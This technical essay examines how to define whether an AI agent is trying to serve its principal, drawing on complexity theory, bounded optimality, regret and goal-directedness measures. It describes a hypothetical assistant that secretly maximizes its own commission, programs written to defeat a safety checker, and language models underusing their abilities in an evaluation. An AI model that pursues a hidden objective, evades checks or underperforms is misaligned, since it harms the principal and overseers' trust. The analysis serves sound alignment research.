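For any single bet on a formula, one of two trivial programs, "always accept" or "always decline", makes the best choice. Over 20 unrelated bets, an agent that tosses a coin each time has about one chance in a million of matching an exact maximizer on all of them, so among a million such agents, one probably would. The exact standard is only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't imply that this agent is trying. But a coin-tosser can meet the standard by luck, while a careful assistant that gets 19 of the 20 bets right fails it.

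Russell and Subramanian discuss a milder case, a chess program that makes the best use of limited time. They expect it to pick the same move as a perfect player in most positions. They call the match "accidental" in a sense, because the program might have abandoned the move if it had thought longer.

Given enough time, a creature that acts at random will by luck do some of the things appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires. Cherniak therefore adds that an agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. He also notes that his condition has implications for what the agent would do in other circumstances, which a record of what it did doesn't show.

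### Two assistants at 95%

Suppose two assistants each order 100 kinds of goods for the same principal. The value of each good depends on the rest of the order. The best possible order is worth 100 units to the principal, and ordering nothing is worth 0.

One assistant searches for the best order for the principal and runs out of time when the best it has found is worth 95. The other tries only to maximize its commission. Every supplier pays a fixed commission on each item, so this assistant can do that exactly by picking the highest-paying supplier for each kind of good. By coincidence, its order is also worth 95 to the principal.

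Both fail the exact standard, and both pass if it is relaxed to allow a shortfall of 5 units. No margin separates them, because they don't differ in the value of their orders. This is also a problem for anyone who gives up the exact standard as a definition but hopes to measure trying by the distance from it.

The two assistants act differently when circumstances change. With another hour, the first may find a better order, while the second has nothing left to look for. If the principal points out an order worth 98, the first takes it and the second checks its commission. If a supplier of useless goods doubles its commission, only the second has a reason to switch. An observer who knew all this would say that only the first assistant was trying to serve the principal.

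The second assistant can maximize exactly because commissions add up item by item. Camara's theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time assistant can maximize the principal's expected utility exactly on every menu when the principal is risk-averse about total income. So a polynomial-time assistant that always maximizes some objective exactly must have an objective other than that principal's utility.

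## What a definition of trying must give up

No buildable agent can have all the features that made the exact standard attractive, so anyone replacing it has to choose which to give up. The table lists six of these features and the results that rule them out. Some of the results rule a feature out only if P differs from NP or from a larger complexity class.

| Feature of the exact standard | What puts it out of reach |
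| --- | --- |
| Exact optimality | Optimal planning with hidden state is PSPACE-hard, even over a few steps |
| Coverage of every computable environment | No computable policy is optimal under AIXI's prior |
| Fully coherent credences | Exact inference in Bayesian networks is #P-hard |
| A guaranteed approximation | Always coming within 0.49 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is NP-hard in POMDPs |
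| Independence from any stated budget or class of problems | For every time limit, some problem defeats every program that keeps to the limit but not one with more time |
| A test that an overseer can run | Evaluating even a small policy is PP-complete, and no finite rulebook certifies every safe program |

Full coverage fails even if the agent has unlimited time to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as it gains experience. Such an agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. No computable policy meets this standard in every deterministic computable environment. As in the argument about AIXI, the proof constructs an environment in which a given policy fails, but it does not cover policies that make random choices.

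A definition that agents can meet therefore has to mention how much they can compute or what problems they face. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) includes such a limit, describing an agent as a system that pursues goals under bounded resources.

### Checking a policy that already exists

Evaluating the policy an agent already has is computationally hard, even if an overseer doesn't search for the best one. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that calculating the expected total reward of a small policy in a POMDP is PP-complete. Finding the best small policy is NP^PP-complete.

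Evaluating a policy can be hard even in a simple game. An agent watches *n* fair coin tosses, then says yes or no, earning 1 unit for yes and nothing for no. Its policy is a short program that reads the tosses as values for the variables of a formula and says yes if the formula is true. It is easy to work out what the policy does after any one run of tosses. But its expected reward is the share of all 2ⁿ assignments that satisfy the formula. To decide whether the policy earns more than 1/2 on average, an overseer must therefore determine whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, which is the question that defines the complexity class PP.

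Sampling gives the overseer a good estimate of the policy's value, but it can't settle close cases. To test for exact optimality, the overseer would also need to know that no other policy does better.

### No rulebook for safe programs

Another theorem concerns overseers who read an agent's code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. One rule forbids programs from ever performing a certain action, "opening the safe". The gatekeeper has a rulebook of permitted programs, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for each entry in finite time. The rulebook is sound if it never certifies a program that would open the safe.

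For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would be unsound. So no certificate exists, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The rulebook therefore omits a program that is safe. Since the program consists of the rulebook's checker plus a short wrapper, a rulebook of *n* bits omits a safe program of about *n* bits.

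If the rule is that a program must never open the safe, a checker can at least confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no algorithm can list all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

Pérez-Acle also proves a more general result about rules that classify programs only by their visible behavior. If some programs pass such a rule and others fail, no rulebook can certify every program that gets the same result as one that never visibly does anything, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later. A purely behavioral definition of trying is a rule of this kind. No rulebook can therefore identify all the assistants that aren't trying if an idle assistant counts as not trying, or all those that are trying if it counts as trying.

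A time limit makes these questions decidable, but an always-correct checker must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. An agent that wants to pass the test without serving its principal is a greater risk, because that agent has a reason to write programs that defeat the checker.

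The overseer can instead use a conservative list that leaves out some good programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, does this by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe. Or the overseer can require something that a finite record can establish, such as whether an assistant asked its principal before its first deletion. The record would not show whether the assistant heeded the answer.

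### Combinations that survive

An agent that was exact, general and fast would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Agents can still have some of these properties without the others.

An agent can be both exact and fast on restricted classes of problems. The assistant with two files is exactly optimal, and so is an assistant that orders goods separately for a principal whose utility is additively separable. Exact inference is also fast in networks of low treewidth. Each guarantee holds only within its class, and the agent may not know when a problem falls outside it.

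A general agent can be nearly optimal in the limit of unlimited thought about a single decision. For example, a program can approach an epsilon-optimal version of AIXI's choice if it may revise its answer indefinitely. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is about unlimited experience, and it implies that no deterministic program can be optimal in every computable environment, even in that limit. Optimality in either limit would not guarantee anything by a particular deadline.

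Agents can be both general and fast if they come with no guarantee. A language model will attempt almost any task someone describes, usually within minutes. Users can see that it often does well, but for most tasks they can't tell how much better the best policy would have done.

### Five replacements

Several existing proposals could replace the exact standard. Each can be read as a definition of trying, though not all were intended that way.

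| Replacement | What the agent has to do | What the definition gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program for its machine and its tasks | Independence from the machine, and any easy way to check |
| Vanishing regret | Lose less and less compared with the best policy, in every world of some class | Coverage of all computable worlds, and any guarantee about early mistakes |
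| Satisficing | Reach a preset level of expected utility | Optimality, and any reason to improve beyond the level |
| Resource-rational targets | Choose the method with the best expected benefit after costs | Policies that no method in its toolbox would find |
| Goal-directedness relative to capability | Do as well as its own abilities allow | Comparison with the best possible policy, and tasks that don't split into parts |

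### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian define a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where *L*_M is the set of programs that the machine *M* can run and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in the environments **E**. Thinking has a cost here because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A machine with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold at most about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them must do best, so an agent that meets the standard always exists.

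"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" finds the best program for some simple machines. Suppose an agent has three methods of making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent must then use its best answer so far. The slowest method alone is worth only 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time in only 30% of cases. Running the two-second method and then the five-second one is worth 0.25, and no sequence does better. In a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, the best sequence of networks and the best single network both did best overall when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence outperformed the single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

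Bounded optimality is still a very strict definition of trying. It requires an agent to run the best possible program for its machine, and nobody knows how to find that program for a task like chess. Christiano's hardworking human assistant would almost certainly fail to meet this standard. Moving an agent to a faster machine can also disqualify it, even if its behavior and aims stay the same, because the faster machine may be able to run a better program.

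Russell and Subramanian offer a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program qualifies if, on sufficiently complex problems, it would do at least as well as any rival when run on a machine faster than the rival's by some constant factor. If the deadline is unknown, an agent can run in turn the programs that are best for time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted work.

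### Vanishing regret

An agent's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for its actual environment would have gotten. In her learning-theoretic agenda, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy seeks guarantees that regret becomes small over a suitable class of environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows is well understood for restricted classes, such as Markov decision processes with finitely many visible states.

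The class of environments has to be restricted because an agent can't explore enough to rule out every surprise. Suppose that in one world "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. An agent whose shortfall shrinks to zero, and not merely on average, must eventually stop trying long runs of "down" there. But in another world, a sufficiently long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for each later "down". The agent never finds out which world it is in, so in the second world it falls short by at least 1/4 forever. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of worlds to show that, if discounting is computable, no policy, computable or not, can make its shortfall vanish in this sense in every computable environment.

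Irreversible mistakes are a more practical problem. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in a state it can't escape counts as optimal if no other policy could do better from there. For example, an assistant that permanently deletes a needed file on its first day may still count as optimal from the second day on. Measuring regret from the beginning would include the loss, but an agent that has to learn by experiment can't guarantee low regret by that measure when a single experiment may be disastrous.

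### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon studied satisficing, in which an agent thinks until it finds a solution that meets a preset aspiration level. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a similar standard for advanced AI, under which an agent's behavior should be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" to almost everyone who interacts with it or is affected by it.

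An agent that seeks only a fixed level of expected utility, rather than the maximum, still faces the hardness theorems. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs with short horizons. Satisficing is easy only if a known method reaches the level, or if the agent may lower the level when it fails.

Someone also has to choose the level. In the file problem, a level of 3 admits assistants that wait for a lead of two, three or four, while a level of 6 admits none. A low level can also admit an assistant that stops as soon as it has done enough, even if one more minute of work would help its principal a great deal. Stopping then is acceptable in many jobs, but it seems to fall short of trying as hard as possible, which is how Christiano describes the human assistant.

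### Resource-rational targets

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from a different ideal, in which an AI system does what the people it affects would agree to under fair conditions. Working out that agreement is usually too expensive, so the system chooses among cheaper methods. It can follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation or ask the people themselves. The objective is

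$$\max_{m} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that method *m* produces, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain from it, and *C* is the cost of using the method. With one principal, this becomes the principal's expected gain minus the cost of finding the plan.

Levine and colleagues note that the approach could also serve other ideals, such as maximizing overall well-being. The search is manageable because the agent compares a few methods instead of all policies. But the agent must still estimate how well each method will work, and exact expected values can be intractable even with only two options. The result also depends on which methods the agent was given, so an agent with only one bad method would meet the standard by using it.

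### Goal-directedness relative to capability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, come closest to measuring effort. They ask how much of its own ability an agent uses toward a given goal:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

The *V* terms are the expected total rewards from the agent's own policy, from random actions, and from the best policy that an agent with the same capabilities could follow. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it performs the same as random actions would. An agent with poor abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

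Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. This problem is NP-complete in general, but five blocks allow only 15 divisions. In a third task, the model also had to build the two towers despite disturbances, and in a fourth it had to measure the blocks as well.

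To estimate what a model could do, they also tested each skill separately. In the tallest-tower task, they asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it believed were tallest. The model's actual score came from 30 runs of the full task with each number of blocks.

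Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once measured each block a single time, said it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Both scored very high on the third task without doing it perfectly, so the measure does separate effort from skill. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

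The measure assumes a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model equally lazy on both would appear to have low ability and could score 1. The method also needs tasks that divide into parts. And we can't tell from the score whether a model falls short because it is pursuing something else, such as the short answers its training may have rewarded.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. Researchers can then check whether the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs. Such evidence might distinguish the assistant that ran out of time from the one that was maximizing its commission, even though their orders were equally good.

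### The two files again

Bounded optimality and goal-directedness lead to different judgments of the assistant that must delete one of two files. Suppose its machine can run only programs of the form "ask until one file leads by *k*, then delete it". Some assistants can track any lead, while others have so little memory that they must delete a file by the time the lead reaches two. The zero point for goal-directedness is −45.5, the average score of an agent that picks randomly among asking and the two deletions until it has deleted a file.

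| Leads the assistant can track | Lead at which it deletes | Expected utility | Exact standard | Bounded optimality | Goal-directedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 3 | 5.2 | Passes | Passes | 1 |
| Any | 2 | 4.0 | Fails | Fails | 0.98 |
| Up to 2 | 2 | 4.0 | Fails | Passes | 1 |
| Any | 1 | −7.5 | Fails | Fails | 0.75 |
| Up to 2 | 1 | −7.5 | Fails | Fails | 0.77 |

Under both bounded optimality and goal-directedness, the assistant with little memory is not at fault for stopping at a lead of two. Bounded optimality does not distinguish among the other assistants that fall short, but under goal-directedness, an assistant that stopped at a lead of two when it could have waited for three is penalized only slightly.

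An assistant that deletes a file after a single answer still gets a goal-directedness score of about 0.75, even though it loses 7.5 units on average, because random behavior does much worse in this problem. Designers who defined trying by goal-directedness would have to decide what score is high enough, and the right threshold could differ between tasks.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Another way to repair the exact standard is to subtract a penalty for thinking from the utility, so that an agent has to think only for as long as thinking is worthwhile. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a principle of this kind in 1971. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision.

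*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. More planning may improve the route, but it uses power while the storm gets closer. The paper proves that, for fully observed planning problems, finding the best balance between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the rover's planning method to the end. But the proof relies on running that method to the end and recording every step, so the rover might have to solve the whole problem before it learned whether solving it was worth the time. The calculation also leaves out the time spent finding the balance, so the regress remains.

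People stop the regress of deciding how to decide every day. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) asks what would make it rational to stop at some finite point. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide how to*, argues that the idea of optimal limited reasoning is consistent despite the regress. Continuing the regress past every finite level produces a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way to refine its perceptions. In this model, the agent surely chooses the option it perceives as best. Lipman defends a way of modeling limited agents but does not give them a procedure for finding the option that is actually best. A definition of trying based on this model would have to replace the best policy with the one that seems best to the agent.

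Even a single level of reasoning about reasoning can be intractable. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot at the edge of a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, with equal probability. It gains 2 units if it identifies a staircase and climbs down, 1 if it identifies a hole and jumps over, and nothing if it walks away. A wrong guess destroys it. The robot can run three tests:

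| Test | If yes, the gap could be | If no, the gap could be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the robot inside a building? | A staircase | Any of the three |
| Does a dropped object make a sound? | A staircase or a hole | A hole or a canyon |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | A staircase or a hole | Any of the three |

When both answers are possible, they are equally likely. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since neither of the other tests can identify the gap on its own. With time for two, it should drop an object first and choose the second test based on the result. This plan is worth 5/12 of a unit, compared with 1/3 for any plan that starts with another test. The best first test therefore depends on which tests the robot can run later, as in the formula games used to prove that planning is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm use such a game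 to show that choosing such tests is PSPACE-hard in general. An assistant that has time to ask its principal only a few questions faces the same difficulty.

They also prove that dividing a fixed amount of thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, even if the agent knows exactly how much each extra minute would help. In their example, a newspaper company has a few hours to improve delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it can save 2.5 units by spending three on one city and two on another. With six, it should spend all of them on the remaining city and save 4. The problem would be easy if returns to thinking always diminished, but many algorithms need a setup period before they produce any improvement. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) similarly reports that when an agent divides its time among several searches for a plan and the deadlines are uncertain,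 finding the best schedule is NP-hard.

Conitzer and Sandholm don't regard their results as an argument against reasoning about reasoning. Approximate versions can work well. Lin's algorithms check at each step whether one more moment of planning is worthwhile, assuming it will be the last. They did best in simulations where there was a lot to gain from managing planning time well.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by having the designers choose the program before the agent starts. Their search doesn't use up the agent's time, but it can still be too hard for them to finish.

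### What no theorem takes away

These theorems limit how well an agent can pursue its principal's utility in general. But an agent that can't find the best policy can still have that utility as its aim and use it to decide which outcomes are better. A definition of trying can therefore keep the *U* in the exact standard's formula and give up the requirement that no other policy do better.

Agents and designers can also still compare particular policies. If an assistant in the file problem may ask at most ten questions, its possible results span no more than 120 units. About 80,000 simulated runs of each policy are then enough to show, with at least 90% confidence, that waiting for a lead of three is better than stopping at two. Comparing policies exactly can be PP-hard, but an assistant that finds a clearly better plan for its principal can switch to it without knowing whether an even better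 one exists.
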